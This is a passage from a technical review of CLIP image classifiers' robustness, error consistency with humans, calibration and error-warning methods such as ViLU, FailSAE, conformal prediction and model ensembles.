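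They also tried adding attributes to the prompts, choosing from a large pool the words that best matched sample images of each class. This raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the colour variants, to 55.09%, and by 4.6 points on the ordinary photos, to 85.63%. The gap between the two didn't shrink, so the attributes made the classifier better in general without making it less dependent on colour.

The tested model is one of OpenAI's smallest from 2021, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only 55.3% in this study. On CounterAnimal, the same model lost 23.3 points and OpenAI's L/14 lost 15.1. Larger and newer models may well cope better with unusual colours too, but the 30 points are little help in estimating how much better. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, CLIP models held up better than other ImageNet models on photos labelled for colour, but they may still make many colour-related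 errors.

### Where CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from

In 2021, CLIP became known for losing less accuracy than most ImageNet models when the test pictures differed from ImageNet's (distribution shift). On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test, CLIP models lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet models lost about 12.

Accurate models tend to do better on any test, so researchers compare models at equal ImageNet accuracy. They fit a curve β that predicts an ImageNet-trained model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it lies above that curve:

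$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

If the curve predicts 63% for models with 75% on ImageNet, a CLIP model that gets 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

Besides ImageNetV2, the usual tests were ImageNet-Sketch (sketches), ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions), ObjectNet (household objects) and ImageNet-A (misleading photos). Only ObjectNet deliberately varied the background, and household objects don't have natural habitats as animals do. Like CounterAnimal, ImageNet-A is biased by how its photos were selected, but the bias favours CLIP because the dataset's makers kept photos that a supervised ResNet-50 got wrong.

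CLIP can therefore be robust on these tests and still fail on a polar bear in a meadow. The web is full of captioned drawings, so a sketch of a strawberry resembles images CLIP was trained on. ImageNet seems to contain very few drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained classifiers only on ImageNet's natural photos, and they did about as well on renditions as classifiers trained on random ImageNet subsets of the same size. But photos of polar bears on grass are rare even on the web, so training on web captions does little to weaken the link between the bear and the snow.

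Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP's robustness came from the captions, the loss or the images in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with class labels. The model trained on text was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

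For the reverse experiment, Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned Flickr photos, searched the captions for class names to use as labels, and trained a classifier without a language model. It matched a CLIP model trained on the same photos. Prompts and the contrastive loss also made little or no difference, and earlier work had ruled out the number of pictures as the explanation. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training pictures produces the robustness. Captions help indirectly by making it possible to train on varied pictures that nobody has labelled.

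However, the models in these experiments had low accuracy. The best model trained on ImageNet pictures with their Flickr text reached 31.5% on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and treats the cause as an open question.

CLIP's robustness can't come mainly from having trained on pictures very similar to the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports on models trained without any pictures that were closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures were. These models lost little accuracy and stayed far more robust than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

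The CounterAnimal results also suggest that the errors come from the training data, since filtered collections reduced the drop in accuracy and larger unfiltered ones barely did. Some of DFN's benefit may come from its ImageNet-trained filter, which could have made the collection more like ImageNet. A direct test would be to add photos of polar bears on grass to the training data and check whether the error disappears.

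## Do CLIP models make the same mistakes as people and as each other?

CLIP recognises polar bears less reliably on grass than on snow, a change of background that would hardly affect a person. But people may well make some of the same errors as CLIP, since a blurred or half-hidden animal is hard for anyone to recognise. Accuracy doesn't show how much the errors overlap. If a person and a model each get 90 of 100 pictures right, they may get the same ten wrong or a completely different ten.

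### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency. It is a version of Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters. Two observers, who may be people or models, label the same pictures. They agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree on this share of the pictures by chance:

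$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with that figure:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Error consistency is 0 when the observers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures. It is negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12 of the same pictures, compared with four expected by chance.

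κ takes no account of what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a blurred dog a wolf and a model calls it a teapot, both are wrong, and this counts as agreement. A high κ therefore means that two observers find the same pictures hard, which they could do for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly treat similar errors as a necessary but not a sufficient sign that two observers work in the same way.

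A difference in accuracy also limits κ. An observer who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 95% of the time can agree on at most 85% of pictures. They would agree on 77% by chance, so κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the better observer fails only on pictures that the other one also gets wrong. A model that is much more accurate than people will therefore have a low κ with them, regardless of which pictures it gets wrong.

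### Distorted pictures

Measuring κ requires errors, and people make few on ordinary photos. When people and classifiers sorted unaltered ImageNet photos into 16 broad categories, both were right about 96% of the time, which would leave six or seven errors per observer in a set of 160. Most studies therefore use drawings, silhouettes or distorted pictures, and their results may not apply to everyday photos.

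In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen supervised ImageNet classifiers with ten people on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. On all three kinds of picture, the classifiers shared more errors with one another than the people did. Error consistency (κ) between classifiers and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures.

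*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, found CLIP closer to people. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 answers about 17 sets of altered pictures, and 52 models labelled the same pictures. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 categories such as "dog" and "chair". The researchers showed the pictures briefly to make the comparison fair to models that process a picture in a single pass. People with more time might make fewer errors, and perhaps different ones.

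CLIP scored close to people on every measure in the study, most notably error consistency. On sketches, nearly all models trained only on ImageNet failed on the same pictures, whatever their design. CLIP and a few others trained on very large collections made errors much more like people's. Over all 17 sets combined, however, a substantial gap between CLIP and people remained.

The gap depended on the kind of alteration. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with swapped textures, the more accurate models also made errors that were more human-like. CLIP did best on these sets among the models trained on large collections. On the other twelve sets, which included rotated, noisy and low-contrast pictures, the more accurate models' errors were no more human-like. Models were also more accurate than people on those twelve sets, and unequal accuracies limit κ,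 which may explain part of the gap.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP stood out. The amount of data doesn't seem to be enough, because Noisy Student, a classifier trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but had poor error consistency with people. Better labels don't seem to explain CLIP's robustness either. They had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but that model handled distortions no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's loss did badly on the altered images, so the loss isn't enough by itself. They concluded that the loss and the vision transformer work together, but didn't explain how.

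### Distortions that are rare on the web

CLIP's training data contain many blurred and grainy photos, so they probably included some of the 2021 distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture from tiles of other pictures, another covers it with small stickers, and a third brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers, again choosing among 16 categories, but with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

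A classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP L/14 was right on 57.8% of the pictures, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best person. This classifier and the other CLIP-based models in the study had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so these results are for CLIP's fine-tuned image encoder, not a zero-shot classifier.

Across all models, κ with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the chart caption, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate than people without becoming more like them. They collected only one human answer per picture, so they couldn't calculate how consistent people are with each other. This makes it hard to say how far 0.45 falls short of the κ between two people.

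The accuracies for single distortions support their conclusion more directly. On the pictures with brightened and darkened squares, the classifier built on L/14 got 98.6% right and the average person got 53.1%. With accuracies that far apart, κ could not exceed about 0.03 even if the classifier failed only where people did. On the pictures covered with stickers, the classifier got 22.4% right and the average person got 29.1%.

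Combining easy and hard pictures can raise κ. Suppose two observers each recognise 95% of mildly distorted pictures and 10% of heavily distorted ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. If there are equally many of each, κ calculated over all the pictures is 0.72. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by calculating κ for each level of distortion and then averaging. Li and colleagues appear to have compared all the answers at once. If so, a κ of 0.45 may partly reflect that all observers do badly on heavily distorted pictures.

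### Shape and texture

One explanation for human-like errors is that a model relies on the shape of an object, as people mostly do. Researchers test this with cue-conflict pictures, which show for example a dog with the texture of a clock. A model's shape bias is

$$\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the pictures for which it names the shape and those for which it names the texture. If a model answers with the shape on 400 of 1,000 pictures, the texture on 100 and something else on 500, its shape bias is 80%. The 500 other answers don't count. People average 96%.

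In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) measured shape bias, accuracy and κ on the 17 sets of altered pictures from 2021. They used CLIP L/14 as a zero-shot classifier, once with the template "A bad photo of a {name}" and once with OpenAI's 80 templates. They also turned Imagen, a Google image generator, into a classifier. This classifier adds noise to a picture, reconstructs it once for each class name, and picks the name whose reconstruction is closest to the original.

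| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one template | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 templates | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B (4 billion images) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Imagen as classifier | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

Both CLIP rows appear to use the same image encoder. If so, the 23-point difference in shape bias comes from the text alone. "CLIP has a shape bias of 80%" therefore describes a combination of encoder, template and class names, and a user with other templates may get a quite different figure.

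The extra templates also raised accuracy by 16 points but left κ almost unchanged. ViT-22B, a very large supervised classifier, has a higher shape bias than either version of CLIP but is no more consistent with people. Imagen has the highest shape bias and is the most consistent with people, so shape bias may be related to human-like errors, but it is a poor substitute for measuring κ.

### Silhouettes

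A filled black silhouette has no texture or colour. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes in 16 categories, for which an earlier study had published the answers of ten people. They didn't give the CLIP models any class names. Instead, they averaged each image encoder's embeddings of the other silhouettes in each category and assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest average. The scores therefore describe only the image encoder, not the text encoder.

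The last column of the table shows how often a model gave the most common human answer, whether or not that answer was right.

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Matches the most common human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.489 (with another person) | – |
| CLIP B/32 | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 78.7% | 0.302 | 68.8% |
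| EVA02-CLIP | 66.2% | 0.216 | 57.5% |
| DINOv2 B | 80.0% | 0.441 | 77.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 | 71.3% |

CLIP is almost as consistent with people as two people are with each other, while the more accurate SigLIP is not. But the models differ less than this suggests. SigLIP recognised only seven more silhouettes than CLIP and matched the most common human answer on one more. The formula for κ implies that CLIP and a person were both right or both wrong about 79% of the time, and SigLIP and a person about 78%. SigLIP's κ is lower mostly because κ corrects for chance agreement, which should be higher for a more accurate model.

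Human observers also vary a lot. Across 45 pairs of people, κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 and averaged 0.489.

Training on captions doesn't guarantee human-like errors on this task. EVA02-CLIP was trained on captions but scored 0.216, below ResNet-50, while DINOv2 nearly equalled CLIP after training on images alone. Newer models' errors aren't always more human-like either. Among the commercial models that answer in writing, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, at 0.589, but the later Opus 4.8 scored 0.389. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the human observers, only four were as consistent with the observers as the observers were with each other.

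Athreya and Malladi also used ordinary photos of objects, but for a different task, in which people had picked the object least like the other two in a set of three. An encoder's choice is the object left over after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. CLIP agreed with people on 49.8% of 500 sets, SigLIP on 45.6% and SigLIP 2 on 43.4%, where guessing would give about 33%. People repeated the common choice 86.3% of the time, so CLIP was again the best encoder but was far from matching people. Which model is most like people depends on the task, however. When the task was to pick the odd colour out of three, SigLIP 2 agreed with people on 65.8% of the sets and CLIP on 50.8%.

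### When the label or the person is wrong

κ counts an answer as right if it matches the label, and about 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong, according to an estimate that Geirhos and colleagues cite. Wrong labels can create agreement between observers who have nothing in common. Suppose a person and a model each misidentify 5% of pictures, independently of one another, so that κ should be 0. If 6% of the labels are wrong, both will nearly always count as wrong on those pictures, often because both named the object correctly. κ then rises to about 0.53.

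Errors in ImageNet's labels mostly don't affect the laboratory studies, because those use 16 broad categories, and a dog labeled as the wrong breed still falls in the dog category. In comparisons on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, some of the errors that models share are probably errors in the labels.

One remedy is to ask many people instead of relying on one label. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) describes CATS4ML, a contest in which ten participants searched a public photo collection for labels that a classifier had probably got wrong. They submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label, such as a photo and the word "muffin". Each pair received 19 human ratings, and most received another 14 in a follow-up task. Parrish and colleagues counted an answer as clear if at least 66% of raters gave it.

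There was no clear answer for 4,104 pairs (38.5%). The remaining 6,564 were used to compare the human consensus with six classifiers developed at Google from 2015 to 2022. All six were right on 1,784 pairs, and none was right on 710 (10.8%). People had submitted the pairs as likely errors, so the 10.8% can't be used to estimate how often classifiers fail on ordinary photos. The six classifiers were variants of one design, Inception V2, and not CLIP models. Still, the result shows that models can agree with one another and contradict nearly everyone who looks at the picture.

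Raters often attributed the errors that all six classifiers made to a visual resemblance, such as an object shaped like a muffin. At least a quarter of the raters gave this explanation for 389 of the 710 pairs (55%) that misled all six classifiers, compared with 207 of the 1,404 rated pairs (15%) that misled only two. For the pairs that misled only two, the most common explanation was an unusual depiction of the object. Comparing these classifiers with each other would therefore reveal many of the failures on unusual depictions but would tend to miss the errors caused by lookalikes.

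People's answers depended on how Parrish and colleagues asked the question. Some raters judged whether a label fitted a picture, and others judged whether a machine's answer was right. Of the picture-label pairs rated in both tasks, 35.8% changed category, usually into or out of "no clear answer". For one picture, 68.4% of raters accepted the label "lipstick", but only 28.6% accepted it when told that the machine had rejected it.

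Raters' answers also depended on where they were from. In one case, 92% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. When a person and CLIP disagree about whether a picture shows a muffin, the person is usually a good judge, but for "physician" or "Thanksgiving" the picture may not contain enough information for anyone to know the right answer.

### How similar are the models' errors?

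Models trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that this is because they can learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on a typical background. If so, training data should affect which errors models share more than network design does, and their tests supported this. Two networks of the same design shared few errors when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have very different designs, shared many more errors after training on the same data.

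Training methods matter as well. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues reported in 2022 that two models' errors differ more, the further apart their training methods are.

Two classifiers that share an image encoder can fail on different pictures. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) cites OpenAI's results for two classifiers that use the image encoder of its largest CLIP model, one zero-shot and the other with class vectors trained on ImageNet's labelled photos.

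| Test | Zero-shot | Trained class vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photos) | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A (misleading photos) | 77.2% | 75.3% |

Both classifiers receive the same embeddings, so only the class vectors can cause the differences. Training fixes many errors on ImageNet and introduces new ones elsewhere. The zero-shot classifier is right and the trained one is wrong on at least 4.7% of the renditions. The share must be larger if training also corrected errors on some renditions.

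Wortsman and colleagues use these differences by averaging the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. When only the class vectors differ, this is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Their experiments suggest that averaging works because the two classifiers' predictions complement each other.

CLIP models trained on different data also make different mistakes. The LAION-C study included a classifier built on OpenAI's L/14 and one built on a larger OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. After fine-tuning, their ImageNet accuracies were almost equal, at 88.3% and 88.6%. On the pictures with brightened and darkened squares, they scored 98.6% and 88.2%, so at least a tenth of those pictures misled only the OpenCLIP version. On the pictures rebuilt from tiles, they scored 52.6% and 45.2%. The two models also differ in size and input resolution, so the data may not be the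 only cause.

Westerhoff and colleagues' photos of objects next to handwritten notes allow a cleaner comparison, between two zero-shot models of the same size. The accuracy of OpenAI's L/14 and OpenCLIP's L/14 differs by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by more than 20 points on these photos. So on more than a fifth of the photos, OpenCLIP's model must have named the object while OpenAI's answered with the written word.

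### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

Predictive multiplicity means that models with about the same overall accuracy give conflicting answers in individual cases. Overall accuracy doesn't show these conflicts because each model's extra errors in some cases offset its extra correct answers in others.

Error consistency gives the size of the conflict. The share of pictures on which exactly one of two models is right is

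$$1-c_{\text{obs}}=(1-\kappa)(1-c_{\text{exp}})$$

and if both models have accuracy p, this becomes

$$2p(1-p)(1-\kappa)$$

If two models each have 75% accuracy and a κ of 0.5, one would be right and the other wrong on 18.75% of images, or 9,375 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. You couldn't infer this from their accuracies alone. Even with a κ of 0.8, there would be 3,750 such images. The models may also give different wrong answers to the same image, which would make the total number of conflicting answers higher.

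Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two models fail on the same images. OpenAI's L/14 is right on 75.5% of ImageNet and OpenCLIP's on 75.2%. With these accuracies, the share of images that exactly one model gets right could be anywhere from 0.3% to 49.3%.

Higher accuracy reduces the conflicts but doesn't make the remaining errors any more alike. If two models are each 95% accurate and their κ is 0.5, exactly one of them is right on 4.75% of pictures, so nearly half of each model's errors are ones the other avoids. Someone who picks a model for its price or speed is therefore also choosing which pictures it will get wrong, and this can't be seen from the accuracy figures.

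Rewording the prompt can produce similar disagreements within a single zero-shot model. Two prompt templates may give the same accuracy but classify some photos differently, even though the image embeddings are identical. Running both templates on a few thousand unlabelled photos and counting the changed answers would show how many predictions depend on the wording.

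## Can confidence or a second model warn of an error?

Studies of shared errors rely on labelled pictures, but a classifier in use has no labels to check its answers against. Users could instead flag doubtful answers using the classifier's own confidence or its disagreement with a second classifier.

### Calibration

A zero-shot classifier's confidence is the softmax probability of its top class. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

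The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a classifier labels 60 photos with an average confidence of 95% and gets 51 of them (85%) right. It labels another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

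Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a model's confidence. It divides all the scores by one number, fitted on labelled pictures, before the softmax. For a CLIP model, this is the same as changing the logit scale. Halving the scale from 100 to 50 would lower the 94% for "waffle iron" in the earlier example to 74%. The top answer always stays the same, so temperature scaling doesn't fix any errors.

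In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models were well calibrated for their accuracy. Tu and colleagues tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models and found that calibration depends on the training data. The 2021 result came mostly from models trained on OpenAI's data. Models trained on LAION were calibrated differently, and those trained on a subset of 80 million LAION pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

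Temperature scaling removed most of this disadvantage. Tu and colleagues fitted the temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested on the other half, where the zero-shot CLIP models were then better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. Calibration also improved on other kinds of pictures, including the misleading photos of ImageNet-A, where the other models didn't clearly improve. Changing the number that multiplies a CLIP model's scores may therefore be nearly enough to correct poor calibration.

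The templates affect calibration as well as shape bias. In tests on five of OpenAI's models, a single template gave a lower calibration error than the usual 80, but also lower accuracy.

### Why good calibration can hide a group of errors

Suppose a classifier gives 2,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, and 1,900 are right. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers, even though 40 of the photos show stone bridges and it labelled all of them "steel arch bridge". Its 97% accuracy on the other 1,960 photos offsets the failure on bridges in the average. The expected calibration error (ECE) would be the same if the 100 errors were scattered at random.

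CLIP's real errors can look like this, since it assigned close to 100% confidence to some of its wrong answers about stone bridges. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every picture, so it can't lower the confidence on bridges without lowering it elsewhere. Measuring calibration on bridges alone would reveal the problem, but a person would have to suspect a problem with bridges before running that test.

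Low confidence catches errors where two names are nearly tied, such as a polar bear on grass that CLIP narrowly labels "brown bear". It will miss most errors where a wrong name wins clearly, as "waffle iron" did on photos of waffles.

### Predicting whether one answer is right

Failure prediction gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. A common measure of such scores is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false alarms. The AUC equals the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, so random scores give 50%.

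The simplest score for warning of an error is 1 minus the top probability. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a CLIP B/32 model on 13 datasets, where it averaged 81.8%. Temperature scaling raised the average only to 82.0%, so better calibration hardly helped to identify wrong answers.

The simple scores did worst on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land use on which CLIP's accuracy is 35.8%.

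| Warning score | AUC on EuroSAT |
|---|---|
| Top probability | 64.1% |
| Top probability after temperature scaling | 63.0% |
| Entropy (how widely the probability is spread over the names) | 61.0% |
| BayesVLM (uncertainty about the similarities) | 74.3% |
| Rel-U (learned relations between classes) | 76.3% |

Lafon and colleagues attribute the weak results of top probability and BayesVLM to CLIP's low accuracy on these images, but that can't be the whole explanation. On a dataset of aircraft types, CLIP is right on only 18.1% of the pictures, yet the top probability still reaches 75.7%. Perhaps some names describe satellite images so poorly that CLIP strongly favors the wrong name for whole groups of images.

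Lafon and colleagues' method, ViLU, trains a small network on labelled pictures to recognise CLIP's wrong answers, without changing CLIP itself. The network receives the picture's embedding, the embedding of the predicted name, and a weighted average of the embeddings of all the names on the list. The weights depend on the picture, so the average mostly reflects the names most relevant to that picture.

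On ImageNet, ViLU reached an AUC of 89.5%, compared with 80.8% for CLIP's top probability. Most of the gain came from giving the network the name CLIP had chosen, which raised the AUC from 78.7% with the image embedding alone to 88.8%. With the name as input, the network can learn that "waffle iron" is often a wrong answer, even when CLIP gives it a high probability. ViLU also flagged two errors that the top probability missed: a container ship labelled "ocean liner" and a mailbox among plants labelled "birdhouse".

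ViLU needs labelled examples of the errors to learn such patterns. On ImageNet, it predicted errors better than the top probability did when trained on 2.5% of the available data, which is about 32,000 images if the available data is the full training set. Someone with that many labelled images could also train an ordinary classifier on them.

Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU on captioned web images and applied it to 12 datasets without further training. They measured the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% true positives, so lower is better. ViLU averaged 68.6%, slightly better than the 70.5% for the top probability. They write that ViLU did better on all 12 datasets, but in their own results it did worse on four, including Stanford Cars (84.1% against 73.4%). Most of ViLU's advantage therefore comes from training on labelled pictures from the task itself. It should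 catch the kinds of error that recur in those pictures and miss kinds that don't appear there, such as errors caused by a handwritten note when no training picture has one.

### Naming the type of failure

A warning would be more useful if it also identified the cause of the error. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, September 2026) sorts answers into four groups: correct, wrong on an ordinary picture, wrong because of image corruption such as blur or noise, and wrong because of an adversarial attack.

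FailSAE takes the vectors for the image patches near the end of CLIP's image encoder. A small network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each vector down into features from a set of 49,152. FailSAE averages the features over the image, keeps the 300 strongest and passes them to a classifier that chooses among the four groups. In a last round of training, Ma and colleagues also adjust the autoencoder to make its features more useful for spotting failures.

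| Test set (CLIP B/16) | Right group of four | Average recall per group | AUC, right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 66.3% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 67.2% | 81.4% |

FailSAE's recall, the share of a group's members that it finds, averages well below its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it must miss many cases in at least one of the smaller groups. On ImageNet, the AUC fell to 70.9% for CLIP L/14 and 70.5% for SigLIP.

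FailSAE beat the four methods Ma and colleagues compared it with, which didn't include ViLU. ViLU has a higher figure on ImageNet, but FailSAE's test also included corrupted and attacked pictures, so the figures don't show which is better. Ma and colleagues made those pictures in much the same way as the training pictures, so FailSAE may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of damage.

The features give some idea of what happens inside CLIP when it fails. Of the 1,000 features most often active on pictures CLIP labelled correctly, 703 belonged to particular classes. On ordinary pictures that CLIP got wrong, the figure was 586, and more of the features were ambiguous or related to style.

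The four groups are too coarse to distinguish the errors in ordinary use. A waffle labelled "waffle iron", an apple with an "iPod" note and a polar bear on grass would all count as errors on ordinary pictures. FailSAE also doesn't receive the class names, so a photo of a waffle gets the same warning whether or not "waffle" is on the list, even though adding the name might correct the answer.

FailSAE might also help correct errors caused by handwritten notes. When it reports an attack, a program can slide a mask over the picture to find a region whose removal makes FailSAE much more confident that the answer is correct. On ImageNet, this corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by adversarial patches, which are small areas of the picture altered to mislead the model. A sticky note is also a small area, but FailSAE would first have to report an attack, and it wasn't trained to do so for writing.

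### Several labels instead of one

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any classifier and needs some labelled pictures for calibration but no training.

In the simplest version, each calibration picture gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct name. With n pictures and an allowed error rate α, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score at position

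$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the scores run from smallest to largest. A new picture then gets every name k for which $1-p_k\le\hat q$.

With 99 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.97, every name with a probability of at least 3% goes into the set. In the earlier waffle example, the set would contain the wrong top answer, "waffle iron" (94%), and the right answer, "waffle" (just under 5%), but not "pancake" (just under 2%).

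The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets. On EuroSAT, where the top answer is right only 35.8% of the time, 90% coverage would require sets of two or more names for at least 54% of the images. These larger sets would at least warn users that the classifier is unreliable on satellite images.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the sets contain the right label for only 14% of the pictures in a group that makes up 5% of the total, but for 94% of the rest, the overall rate is still 90%. A separate threshold for each group would fix this, but someone has to know the groups and label enough pictures from each.

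The 90% guarantee also requires that any picture could equally well have ended up among the calibration pictures or the new ones. It no longer applies if the calibration photos show polar bears on snow and the camera then moves to a meadow, or if handwritten notes start to appear in the pictures. If the right name is missing from the label set, as "waffle" is from ImageNet's, no prediction set can contain it.

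Credal prediction keeps all the names but gives each a range of probabilities. A wide range means the data leave the probability uncertain. Such ranges usually come from training many models, which takes too much computation for large ones. Hofman and colleagues get the ranges from a single model by changing its scores.

They add a number t to the score of one class on every picture, which changes its probability from p to

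$$\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1-p+p\,e^{t}}$$

They then calculate the joint probability of the correct labels in a labelled collection after the change. A value of t counts as plausible if it keeps this probability at or above a chosen fraction of its original value. The range runs from the smallest plausible t to the largest. Hofman and colleagues report that this method takes far less computation than training many models and is competitive at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

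The allowed values of t depend on the class but not on the new picture, which limits how well the method can warn of confident errors. Suppose t can lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A probability of 50% then becomes a range from 38% to 62%, but 99.9% becomes a range from 99.8% to just over 99.9%. A stone bridge that CLIP confidently labels "steel arch bridge" would get a very narrow range. Ranges are wide mostly for classes with few labelled pictures and for close decisions, which low confidence already shows.

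### A second opinion

A supervised classifier doesn't take its classes from their names, so it can contradict CLIP where a name has misled CLIP. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities from a supervised classifier, zero-shot CLIP, and a "probe" (a set of class vectors trained on CLIP's image embeddings). It uses the average for both the answer and the warning.

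Suppose a photo shows a viaduct. Zero-shot CLIP gives "steel arch bridge" 99% and "viaduct" 1%. The probe gives them 15% and 80%, and the supervised classifier gives them 5% and 90%. Averaging the three models gives "steel arch bridge" 40% and "viaduct" 57%, so the combination corrects CLIP's error, and its low confidence shows that the models disagreed.

But the probe shares CLIP's image encoder. When someone writes dollar signs across a photo of a dog, the probe and the zero-shot classifier may both answer "piggy bank", with say 90% and 95% confidence. Even if the supervised classifier gives "piggy bank" only 5%, the average of the three is 63%, so the combined answer is still wrong and the drop in confidence is the only warning.

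Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the warnings on pictures whose classes were missing from the label set. The table gives accuracy on known classes, followed by the AUC for distinguishing pictures of those classes from pictures of similar unknown classes. The supervised classifier is a small ResNet-18 and the CLIP model is a B/16.

| Pictures | Zero-shot CLIP | Probe | Supervised | All three |
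|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.0% / 75.1% | 74.6% / 76.9% | 69.2% / 77.7% | 77.3% / 82.2% |
| ImageNet plus altered and harder versions | 59.2% / 66.2% | 61.9% / 60.4% | 48.8% / 63.9% | 64.7% / 68.1% |
| Satellite images | 70.1% / 72.5% | 99.6% / 96.3% | 99.8% / 94.9% | 99.9% / 94.3% |
| Textures | 55.8% / 59.6% | 83.7% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 71.5% | 84.6% / 77.7% |

The combination was the most accurate in every row and gave the best warnings of error on both ImageNet tests. On satellite images and textures, the probe alone gave better warnings, probably because the zero-shot member performed poorly on these images. A combination of three CLIP models of different sizes classified only 68.4% of the textures correctly, less than the single ResNet-18.

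These figures don't measure how well the combination warns of wrong answers about known classes. It should work well when only the class name misleads CLIP, and less well when the supervised classifier relies on the same background as CLIP. The method also needs labelled training images, which many people choose a zero-shot classifier to avoid.

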